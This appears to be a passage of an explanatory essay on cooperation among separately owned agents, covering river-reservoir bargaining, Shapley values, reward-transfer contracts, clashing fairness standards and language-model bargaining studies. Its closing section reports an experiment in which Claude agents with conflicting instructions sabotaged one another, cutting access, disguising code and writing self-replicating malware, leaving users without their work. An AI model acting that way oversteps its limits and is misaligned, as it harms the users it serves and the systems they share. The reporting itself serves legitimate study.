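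Egypt has two of the four objectives, so weighting the objectives equally would give Egypt twice the weight of either neighbour.

The researchers compared three learning methods with EMODPS, which water engineers have used for about a decade. EMODPS starts with many candidate rules for releasing water and simulates the river under each. It then keeps the rules that no other rule beats on every objective and varies them to produce new candidates. GPI-LS, the most successful learning method, trains policies for different weighted sums of the objectives. PCN trains one neural network to aim for whatever combination of results the user requests. CAPQL also uses weighted sums but rewards some randomness in the policy.

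The researchers scored each set of policies by its hypervolume, the volume of all outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a fixed worst case. With two objectives, this is an area. With a worst case of (0, 0), policies that score (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5, and adding one that scores (2, 2) raises it to 6.

| Method | Hypervolume, 2025 | Hypervolume, 2026 | Policies found per run, 2026 |
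|---|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 100% | 845 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 90% | 28 |
| PCN | 10% | 28% | 52 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 20% | 31 |

In 2025, the learning methods trained for 200,000 monthly steps, or about 830 simulated 20-year periods, while EMODPS evaluated 20,000 candidate policies. If each evaluation covered a full 20 years, EMODPS had 24 times as much simulated experience. In the 2026 paper, every method had 48 hours instead, and the gap narrowed. EMODPS still reached a high score within the first hour. On the Susquehanna in the United States, with six objectives, GPI-LS reached only 18% of the EMODPS hypervolume, and the other two methods reached 3% or less.

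A set of policies can score highly without containing a plan the countries would sign. GPI-LS covered similar trade-offs to EMODPS with far fewer policies, and Osika and colleagues suggest that the smaller set may be easier for decision-makers to use. PCN did badly on the water level at the High Aswan Dam, and CAPQL's policies clustered at the extremes. A negotiator relying on either method might conclude that no reasonable compromise existed when the method had failed to find one.

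Even a perfect frontier would not resolve the conflict. In the model, one planner controls all four dams, but Ethiopia is not obliged to release water when the planner chooses. Before accepting any plan, each country would compare it with its disagreement point, which here is what it could get by running its own dams for its own benefit. Someone has to calculate that separately, as Giuliani and Castelletti did for the Zambezi. The countries then have to choose one plan from hundreds and keep to it for 240 months. Osika and colleagues describe the actual negotiations over the Nile as deadlocked.

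Giving every dam its own agent is also not enough to represent separate owners. Fu and colleagues give each reservoir in a simulated grid its own agent, but the overall objective is the sum of all the reservoirs' rewards. The agents therefore divide the work of a single owner, much like the plant controllers with a shared cost.

### Dividing the gain

Madani and Hooshyar (2014), in *A Game Theory-Reinforcement Learning (Gt-Rl) Method To Develop Optimal Operation Policies*, object that a central planner has to assign controversial weights to the operators and their goals. Their method first uses reinforcement learning to estimate what the operators would earn alone, in partial coalitions and all together. It then uses cooperative game theory, which deals with groups able to make binding agreements, to divide the gain from full cooperation. They apply the method to a hypothetical system of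 three reservoirs with three operators.

The partial coalitions matter because two operators might do better by making their own deal. In the example with the dam, the district and the city, suppose the dam and the district could earn $84 million without the city, and the dam and the city could earn $56 million without the district. The district and the city would earn $30 million between them without the dam, the same as if they didn't cooperate, because neither controls when the water arrives.

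The core is the set of divisions that no operator or group of operators could improve on by leaving. Here are four ways to divide the $100 million, in millions of dollars.

| Division | Dam | District | City | Who would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 30 | 45 | 25 | The dam, which earns 40 alone |
| Equal shares of the total | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | The dam |
| Equal shares of the gain | 50 | 30 | 20 | The dam and the district, which earn 84 without the city |
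| Shapley value | 55 | 32 | 13 | Nobody |

If the operators split the gain equally, the dam and the district could earn $4 million more together by excluding the city. An equal split gives every operator $10 million more than it would earn alone, and it is the Nash bargaining solution when the operators can pay one another freely, but it doesn't account for what two operators could earn together. The city can't hold out for more than $16 million, since that is all it adds to what the other two can earn.

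The Shapley value pays each operator the average amount it adds when the operators join one at a time, over every possible order. The city adds $10 million if it joins first or joins only the district, and $16 million if it joins the dam or joins last. Over the six possible orders, the average is

$$\frac{10+10+10+16+16+16}{6}=13.$$

The Shapley value is in the core here, but it isn't always, and the core can be empty. Suppose full cooperation still gained $30 million but any two operators could gain $24 million by themselves. Each pair would then need at least $24 million to stay, which adds up to $72 million for the three pairs. That sum counts each operator twice, so the total gain would have to be at least $36 million. It is only $30 million, so some pair would do better by leaving however the gain was divided.

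*Applying Reinforcement Learning- Cooperative Game Theory (CGT-RL) in the fair distribution* uses the same approach on two real river basins in Iran, the North Karoon and the Zayandeh Rood, where three provinces disagree about water. It trains one learning agent for each province or coalition. The table shows the estimated yearly income in trillions of rials.

| Province | No cooperation | Full cooperation, no payments | Equal shares of the gain | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
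|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isfahan | 479 | 1,642 | 901 | 1,007 | 887 |
| Khuzestan | 422 | 503 | 844 | 798 | 847 |
| Chaharmahal Bakhtiari | 157 | 179 | 579 | 519 | 590 |

The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible. (The study's summary prints the nucleolus figures for Khuzestan and Chaharmahal Bakhtiari the other way round, but its percentages fit the order shown here.)

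Full cooperation more than doubles the total income, from 1,057 to 2,324 trillion rials. Unlike the operators of Kariba, every province would gain even without payments. But Isfahan would gain by far the most, and sharing the gain equally would require it to hand over 45% of its income from the water. The estimated increase is probably too high. The study multiplies the water each province takes by its average income per cubic metre, which assumes that extra water is as valuable as the water the province already uses. Industry in Isfahan may not be able to use that much more water as productively.

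Any division of this kind depends on accurate estimates of what the coalitions could earn. If the learning method found a plan worth only $76 million for the dam and the district, instead of $84 million, equal shares of the gain would appear safe, and the two operators might discover the better plan only after signing. Such errors can be large, since the learning methods produced widely different results on the Nile. The number of coalitions to estimate also grows quickly, from seven with three operators to 1,023 with ten.

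### Payments that change the incentives

To reach the Shapley value in the example, the dam receives side payments of $13 million a year from the district and $12 million from the city. Giuliani's thesis works through a similar case on a hypothetical river. One user diverts 20 units of water and gets a benefit of 62, leaving an ecosystem downstream with a benefit of −3. If the user takes only 14 units, its own benefit falls to 52.52 and the ecosystem's rises to 24.24. A payment of 9.48 makes up the user's loss and still leaves the ecosystem with 14.76. An ecosystem has no money, so somebody has to pay on its behalf, and Giuliani leaves open who should.

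*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced contracts of this kind for learning agents. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between the agents depending on the state and their actions. If every agent accepts, the rule takes effect for the rest of the game. Each agent still chooses its own actions, but now maximises its reward including the transfers.

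The paper illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, a player who defects alone loses 1.5 instead of nothing, and the other loses 1.5 instead of 3. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Both have a reason to sign, since they expect to lose 1 with the contract and 2 without it.

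Other kinds of commitment are weaker. If agents can only give each other voluntary gifts, the game's equilibria do not change. If they can only promise actions, an agent will refuse any promise that would leave it worse off. The operators of Kariba would therefore reject a treaty that only fixed their releases, but they might accept one that also paid for the lost electricity.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts maximize the agents' total reward in any equilibrium without empty threats, provided that everyone can observe the whole state and the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts. They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents on several games. A training method designed for contracts came close to or outperformed a single controller for all the agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the apple-picking games also used to test FCGrad. A single controller should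 in theory do at least as well, so where it did worse, it had probably not learned the best plan.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agents benefit equally. In equilibrium, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain, and the others get only what they would have had without it. If the district proposed the contract in the river example, it would end up with $50 million, the dam with $40 million and the city with $10 million. The dam and the city would have $50 million together, although they could earn $56 million with a deal of their own. The theorem does not cover such a separate deal, because in its model the only alternative to the proposed contract is no contract.

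*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also uses only transfers of reward, because a contract that prescribes actions may have to specify what everyone does in every possible state. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of encouraging cooperation among six language models. The models consistently defected in one-off games. Contracts, and mediators to which the players could delegate their decisions, worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when partners varied. River operators at least keep the same neighbours, but downstream operators can retaliate only by withholding payment, since they can't withhold water.

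### When the money or the water does not come

In these experiments, as Christoffersen and colleagues put it, "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract," because the transfer is part of the agents' reward. But two countries may have no court that can collect an unpaid bill, so each has to be better off keeping the agreement than breaking it.

Whether cooperation lasts depends partly on who moves first. Suppose the dam's operator in the example holds water back until summer and is paid afterwards, and one missed payment ends the cooperation for good. If the city does not pay, it saves $12 million once and then loses $3 million in every later year, so it is better off paying only if its discount factor is at least 0.8. If the district and the city pay in advance, the dam's operator could take the money and release the water in winter anyway, gaining $10 million once and losing $15 million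 in every later year. A discount factor of 0.4 is enough to prevent that. Payment in advance is therefore safer in this case, and the operator with the smallest share of the gain is the most likely to default on a later payment.

A contract also needs a way to establish who broke it. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a simpler contract is enough if every breach leads to a state that could not have occurred otherwise. Rivers often don't meet this condition, since low flow below a dam may mean that the operator kept the water or that little rain fell. The downstream operator can tell the difference only if it knows the upstream reservoir's inflow and water level. Information exchange therefore does more than improve planning, because the operators can't enforce a contract about releases without it.

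Imperfect forecasts are another difficulty. In Giuliani's model of the Zambezi, forecasts explained about 77% of the variation in monthly inflow to the three upstream reservoirs. Suppose two operators expect 200 units of water and the upstream operator promises to pass on 100. If only 120 units arrive, the fixed promise leaves the upstream operator with 20, a cut of 80%. A promise to pass on half the inflow would give each operator 60, a cut of 40%. Sharing the inflow equally divides the risk more evenly, but a city that needs at least 80 units would still run short.

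A dry year also makes a breach more tempting, because water is worth more to whoever keeps it. Giuliani tested this on his hypothetical river by letting individual users favour themselves when flow was low. In one case, a user gained about 1.5 units of benefit while the others lost almost 8. A fixed penalty based on an average year may be too small to prevent a breach in a dry one. The transfers in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts can vary with the state, so a penalty could rise as the reservoirs fall, if the operators agree on the measurements.

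None of these studies reports that the operators of a real river have adopted its method. The Iranian study uses data from real basins, but its agents only calculate what cooperation would be worth. On the Zambezi, Zambia and Zimbabwe manage Kariba together through an authority that includes ministries from both countries, but this arrangement does not extend to Mozambique. Giuliani describes the basin's operators as independent and non-cooperative.

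## Systems trained to different standards of fairness

The river operators could divide the gain from cooperation equally, by the Shapley value or by the nucleolus. Each method follows a different principle of fairness and gives the operators different amounts. Human negotiators can argue about which principle to use. If separate owners train AI systems to negotiate for them, each system may have a different principle built in. Two systems can then fail to agree even though both were trained to reach a fair deal.

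### Three fair agreements and no deal

Suppose two systems can settle on agreement X, Y or Z. If they do not settle on the same one, both get nothing.

| Agreement | System 1 | System 2 | Sum | Product | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 5 |
| Z | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 27.04 | 5.2 |

X has the largest sum, Y the largest product (the Nash bargaining solution) and Z the highest minimum share. Suppose system 1's owner trained it to maximise the sum, and system 2's owner trained it to maximise the minimum share. System 1 holds out for X, system 2 holds out for Z, and both get nothing. System 1 would have earned a reward of 5.2 by accepting Z, or system 2 a reward of 2 by accepting X.

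This can happen even if neither system is selfish. If the owners had swapped rules, each system would insist on the agreement that is worst for itself, and both would still get nothing.

As in the room with two controllers, the units of reward can change which agreement is chosen. If system 2's designer multiplies its reward by ten, the three agreements are worth 20, 50 and 52 to it. Z now has the largest sum and X has the largest minimum share, the reverse of the earlier result. Y still has the largest product.

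The product also has faults. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare these three welfare functions with a fourth, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. This rule makes the ratio of the two systems' gains as close as possible to the ratio of their maximum possible gains. All four functions select a point on the Pareto frontier and treat the systems alike if they swap places, but they differ in other ways.

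| Property | Sum | Smallest share | Nash product | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one system's units has no effect | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an agreement that nobody chooses has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Improving an agreement never makes a system worse off | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The three agreements illustrate the last two rows. If X were worth only 8 to system 1, Y would have the largest sum. Raising that value to 10 gives X the largest sum, and system 2's reward falls from 5 to 2 although no agreement got worse. The product has the same fault, but it would favor X only if X were worth more than 15 to system 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects Y here, but adding a fourth agreement worth 30 to system 1 and 0.1 to system 2 would make the rule select X.

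An owner could reasonably prefer any of the four. Testing a system against a copy of itself would not reveal the danger, because the two copies would follow the same rule.

### When fairness has one answer

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases in which owners train their systems independently, according to inconsistent welfare functions. They have in mind, for example, two companies that build negotiating systems and deploy them without consulting each other. Such disagreement arises only in what they call a bargaining problem, a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the owners rank differently.

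They illustrate this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, also known as battle of the sexes. Two players want to attend the same concert but may prefer different composers, and both get nothing if they go to different concerts.

| Version | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Symmetric | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Asymmetric | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

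In pure coordination, the players have nothing to disagree about. In the symmetric version, they can settle their disagreement by following a coin toss that both can see, which gives each an average payoff of 2.5. The coin toss is optimal under every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which.

The asymmetric version has no such obvious answer. Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 against 4), but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more (2 against 1). Choosing by a fair coin gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, and the product of these, 4.5, is higher than the product of 4 from either concert.

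Symmetry helps only if the systems use the coin. Stastny and colleagues note that LOLA, one of the learning methods they tested, would also fail in the symmetric version without modification.

Impartiality also limits which demands count as a standard of fairness. Suppose two players must choose between rewards of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial rule ranks (15, 10) equally with (10, 15), which is better for both players than (1, 11). An impartial rule that respects the Pareto frontier therefore cannot favour (1, 11), and a system that holds out for it is being greedy.

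### Training the systems apart

Stastny and colleagues tested four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative outcome that everyone can recognise. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid. Each player gains 1 for any coin they pick up and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour.

The repeated asymmetric concert game and a new version of the Coin Game are the other two, and both are asymmetric bargaining problems. The new Coin Game has two kinds of coin. Both players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the players the largest total reward. A rule that also takes equality into account sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take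 a Disagreement coin.

LOLA does not require a welfare function. Each agent adjusts its policy while allowing for how the change will affect what the other agent learns next. The second method, a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does require one. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises the chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the other agent's reward, and it switches to punishment when it detects a breach. The researchers trained some of these agents on the sum of the returns, $V_1+V_2$, and others on an inequality-averse rule,

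$$w=V_1+V_2-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|e_1-e_2|\,\big],$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running totals of each agent's recent rewards and β sets the penalty for a gap between them.

Choosing a single welfare function to score the results would have taken sides in the very disagreement under study. The researchers therefore gave each pair of policies π its best score under any of the rules in use:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\max_w\frac{w(\pi)-w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'}w(\pi')-w(\pi^d)},$$

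where $\pi^d$ is what happens when cooperation fails. A score of 0 means failure, and 1 means that the outcome is ideal by at least one rule.

In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated when they met. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and agents with different welfare functions did much worse.

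In the concert game, LOLA agents settled on different concerts in different training runs, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other. No one had given them a standard of fairness, so an owner may build one into a system without choosing it.

The agents failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, one agent kept choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky, and neither reacted because neither treated this as a breach. In the new Coin Game, the agents sometimes mistook each other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

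The evidence is clear for small two-player games, but some of the comparisons are less clean. In the concert game, some agents trained on the sum learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. In the new Coin Game, almost all the LOLA agents favoured equality, so the researchers labelled the ones slightly closer to the largest sum "utilitarian". Pairing these with the others caused little extra failure, as expected for such similar agents.

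### Accepting more than one standard

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. They call the resulting policies norm-adaptive. The agent starts with one welfare function from its set. If the other agent seems to be following a different but acceptable one, the first agent draws again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the welfare functions.

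The random draw matters because two agents that each switched to the other's rule would still disagree. With two rules, they have an even chance of matching each time they draw, so they need two draws on average. Once their rules match, neither agent has a reason to draw again.

The table shows the scores in the new Coin Game. The rows list the rules the first agent accepts, and the columns list those the second accepts.

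| First agent | Second: sum only | Second: inequality-averse only | Second: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score rises from 0.12 at the impasse to 0.69 if the second agent becomes flexible and to 0.91 if the first does. But flexibility can also lower the score. A first agent that accepted only the sum scored 0.82 with a partner of the same kind but 0.69 with a flexible one, although in theory accepting a larger set of standards should never hurt.

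Different rules caused trouble in only one of the two pairings. The other pairing, an inequality-averse first agent with a second agent trained on the sum, scored 0.92, probably because the first agent benefits more from the Cooperation coins. If so, it would have let its partner take extra coins, but the partner never tried to. In this game, two standards clash when each favours the agent trained on it.

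### The price of being open

A flexible agent is also easier to exploit. If it accepts either rule and its counterpart accepts only one, the two end up using the counterpart's rule. Suppose each owner of the two systems choosing between X, Y and Z must decide whether to build a system that insists on the rule that favours it or one that accepts either rule, the sum or the smallest share. Two systems that accept either rule each pick one at random until their picks match, which gives X half the time and Z half the time.

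| | System 2 open | System 2 insists on smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 open | 7.6 and 3.6 | 5.2 and 5.2 |
| System 1 insists on sum | 10 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Two open systems do well, but either owner could do better by making its own system insist. If one system insists, the other should be open, and each owner wants its own to be the one that insists, so the owners face another bargaining problem. There is also an equilibrium in which both owners choose at random, and in it both systems insist about 14% of the time.

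Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off goes beyond their algorithm. Suppose two systems trained on the sum have settled on X, where system 2 gets 2. If system 2 could get more by acting as though it cared about the smallest share, it would, and X would no longer be an equilibrium. System 1 must therefore keep such a partner from getting more than 2. By the same reasoning, a system 2 trained on the smallest share must keep a partner that insists on the sum from getting more than 5.2. When these two systems meet, system 1 can get at most 5.2 and system 2 at most 2 without either becoming exploitable, which is worse for both than Y.

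The paper states this ceiling for any pair of conflicting welfare functions, but the equilibrium argument supports it only when each system follows the rule that favours its own side. That pairing was also the only one that failed in the new Coin Game. The systems may also end up far below the ceiling. If both mistake disagreement for cheating and punish it permanently, each may get no more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it.

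The trade-off remains even when the systems can communicate, because a greedy system can claim to follow a principle as easily as a sincere one can. System 1 could claim that its goal is the largest total when its goal is only to get 10. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that language-model agents could commit to shared values when they negotiate, but leaves open how to detect false commitments.

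Changing what the systems can do has more effect. If system 1 can transfer a unit that both value equally to system 2, they can choose X, transfer 4 units and end with 6 each. This outcome has the largest sum, product and minimum share, so the systems no longer disagree. The disagreement returns if there is no common unit or no way to transfer it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players that act through computer programs. Each program keeps its original way of bargaining, but the two can "renegotiate" a bad result into one that is at least as good for both. In the example, they could replace the impasse with a random draw that selects X 40% of the time, Z 23% of the time and otherwise nothing. The draw gives the systems averages of 5.2 and 2, exactly what each would have got by giving way. Replacing the impasse with Y would be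 better for both, but the owners would have to agree on Y in advance, and system 1's owner might propose X.

The original experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's reward function. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell whether the other has a different standard of fairness or is selfish.

### What language models do when they disagree

Few owners choose a welfare function for a language model. The model learns bargaining habits in training, much as the LOLA agents did, and most tests measure those habits rather than a standard of fairness.

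Repeated versions of the concert game give mixed results. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the final rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round instead of taking turns as people usually do. Coordination improved significantly when the model had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

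Some newer models still have this problem. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 0.47 to 0.60 in the concert game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, on a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome. The models in this test played against copies of themselves, so a difference in training cannot explain the failures, but identical systems can still fail when both hold out for their own side.

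Conversation does not reliably help either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the concert game, where Llama 4 Maverick did slightly worse with messages. The researchers ran the concert game fewer times to save computing costs, so the difference may be noise.

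Language models seem more likely to accept a poor deal than to reach no deal in open-ended bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that they accepted most offers, whereas programs designed to maximise their gains often refused. This makes the models easy to exploit, though an impasse is unlikely. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a set of 160 buyer–seller tasks, 21.2% of Claude's agreements and 14.5% of GPT-5.4's reached the Pareto frontier. Only 8.5% and 8.1%, respectively, were both efficient and fair, even though a split of roughly 28 to 72 counted as fair.

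Some models default to equal shares of a resource. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that both agents requested the same amount in 12.5% of rounds, and that almost half of those rounds had a suboptimal result. An equal split is easy for both agents to guess, so it can prevent an impasse. But if one agent's project needs more of the resource, both may do better with unequal amounts.

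How often a model cooperates also depends on its developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including games between models from different developers. Rates of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and developer predicted these rates better than model size did. Coordination scores varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85.

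Affonso also used the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share of a total and get it only if the claims fit within that total. When different models played each other, they mostly claimed between 32% and 51%. Claims in that range exceed the total only when both are near the top, so most pairs should reach a deal. Some deals would leave part of the total unclaimed, such as 36% if both models claimed 32%.

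These habits can change with an update. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Two companies' systems that work well together could stop doing so after one company upgrades. However, a model that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have no idea of fairness at all, rather than a different one.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, come closer to testing fairness itself. Two language-model agents debate for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing time among eight patients. The researchers intend the scenarios to have no allocation that is best by every welfare function. One agent receives documents about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The other either receives no framework or is told to favour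 certain demographic groups over clinical need.

The final joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. The agent with the framework moderated its biased partner's position but did not fully persuade it. It also did not consistently follow its own framework, so written principles may constrain a language model less than a reward function constrains a trained controller. That could make an impasse less likely, but an owner could not rely on the system to defend the standard it was given. Only one agent in each debate had a framework, so the experiment does not show what two agents with different frameworks would do, especially if they were penalized for failing to agree.

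### One system for both owners

The owners could avoid a clash between two systems by building one together, but they would still have to agree on how much weight each owner's reward receives. If the first owner's reward has weight *w* and the second's has weight 1 − *w*, the system chooses X when *w* is above 3/7, Y when it is between 0.2 and 3/7, and Z when it is below 0.2. The dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about *w*, which the owners can have before they deploy anything.

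The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the owners have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their rewards. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that this no longer holds when the owners' beliefs differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, but no fixed weights on their values can produce it. With equal weights, for instance, the robot always splits the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30.

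The plan amounts to a bet. In general, a Pareto-optimal system multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to everything the system has observed. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2],$$

where *o* is the record of observations, $P_j(o)$ is the probability that owner *j*'s beliefs gave to that record, given the system's actions, and $E_j[U_j]$ is owner *j*'s utility as that owner would forecast it. The owner who predicted events better gains influence. If both owners have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and Harsanyi's result returns.

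Suppose companies A and B share a system that allocates 100 hours of machine time each month. Every month, A assigns probability 0.8 to a rise in electricity prices, and B assigns 0.4. The price does not affect how useful the hours are. Each company's utility is the logarithm of its hours, so an extra hour matters more to a company that has few. The best allocation divides the hours in proportion to the companies' current weights, which start out equal.

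Prices rise in the first month, so the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and company A gets two-thirds of the hours. If prices rise again, the weights become 0.32 and 0.08, and company A gets 80 hours.

| Price changes so far | Hours for company A | Hours for company B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Fall | 25 | 75 |
| Two rises | 80 | 20 |
| One rise and one fall | 40 | 60 |
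| Two falls | 10 | 90 |

Before the first month, company A considers its uncertain allocation as good as a guaranteed 54.8 hours, and company B considers its own as good as 54.2. Each expects to do better than it would under an even split, although there are only 100 hours to share.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small system of this kind. It moves across a grid with two goals, one for each owner. Owner 1 believes that every move succeeds, and owner 2 believes that each move has a 20% chance of failing. In a world where every move succeeds, the system first headed for owner 2's goal, then turned towards owner 1's after eight successful moves. Those eight successes had a probability of 1 under owner 1's beliefs, but 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under owner 2's.

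In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Owner 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the system went to owner 2's goal. An owner who claims to be certain can lose all influence after one event it had ruled out.

### The owner who loses the bet

The bet looks good to each owner only because of their own forecast. Alice and Bob's utilities add up to 40 if they split the cake, but only 30 if one of them takes all of it, whatever the colour. The bet is therefore certain to reduce their total utility by 10, although both owners agreed to it. Whether a shared system should make such bets depends on whether it should respect its owners' beliefs even when at least one owner must be badly wrong.

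The system also has to know what the owners believe. In the reviews that the NIPS conference published with the 2018 paper, one reviewer doubted that owners would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. That reviewer also thought that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. Another thought that cheating would not be a problem, because owners gain influence by supplying beliefs that predict well.

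The machine-time example shows that this second argument is too optimistic. If company A reports a 69% chance of a price rise instead of its real estimate of 80%, the value of the first month's allocation rises from 54.8 to 55.9 guaranteed hours for company A and falls from 54.2 to 52.2 for company B. Company A gains because it still gets most of the hours when prices rise but gives up fewer when they fall.

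An honest owner who loses may also want to leave. Desai and colleagues measured this temptation by repeatedly estimating how much reward the losing owner still expected. In the world where every move succeeded, the estimate for owner 2 stayed high until the system turned away from that owner's goal, then dropped sharply. Critch and Russell's result likewise depends on the owners still being willing to honour the contract after the bets have been settled.

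After two price rises, company B still believes prices will probably fall, and it may think it was just unlucky. By its own forecast, its share of the third month is worth about 25 guaranteed hours. If it could rent 30 hours elsewhere, it would leave, and company A would lose the arrangement just as it began to benefit. The companies could guarantee each other a minimum of 30 hours from the start, which would make the bet smaller but give the loser less reason to leave.

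## Language-model agents given incompatible instructions

Separately trained systems may clash because their owners built in different standards of fairness, but copies of a single model can also clash if people give them incompatible instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude language model sabotaged each other over shared software. Many runs ended in a truce, but some truces left two of the three users without the work they had asked for.

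### Three languages for one backend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions for migrating a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. The researchers told one copy to migrate it to the programming language Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. The backend was on one virtual machine, and the copies ran on three others. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model they tested.

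Much of the analysis of conflicting rewards also applies to incompatible instructions. If only one version can serve the application, no final state satisfies all three instructions, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a true conflict. The agents can also undo each other's work, as the heating and cooling systems did in the room.

Nobody can derive a Pareto frontier or a Nash bargaining solution from an instruction such as "Migrate the backend to Go", because, unlike a reward function, it assigns no number to a half-finished migration or to a working Rust version. A language model may also drop an instruction that no longer seems to be what the user wants, whereas a controller trained on a reward for Go would have no reason to abandon the migration.

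The agents cannot tell from their instructions whether the owners disagree. Three managers might each insist on a different language, or one manager might have sent three requests by mistake or might want three versions to compare. In that last case, three separate copies of the backend would satisfy everyone. As with the two controllers in the room, only the owners can say which is true, so the agents have to ask.

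### From interference to sabotage

If the Go agent installs its version and later finds the Rust version running in its place, the cause could be a fault, an automatic restart, an attacker or a colleague with a different task. According to Anthropic, all the models it tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others', and the sabotage escalated. Agents shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised some of their own code. Anthropic describes some of that code as self-replicating malware.

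An agent's false belief that it is under attack can lead to a real attack. If the Go agent protects its version against a supposed attacker, the Rust agent finds that something is deliberately blocking its work, and it has better grounds for retaliating than the Go agent had.

On the IBM server, one missing number had caused the whole problem. In this case, telling each agent about the others' instructions would show that none of them was hostile, but would not settle which language the backend should use.

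In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that a human developer would have sent a colleague a message. People might take days to resolve the dispute, but the delay gives them time to cool off. Krell also suggests that an attacker could start such a conflict just by making the shared environment look hostile to an agent. Anthropic's experiment did not test this, but it is plausible if agents assume hostility so quickly.

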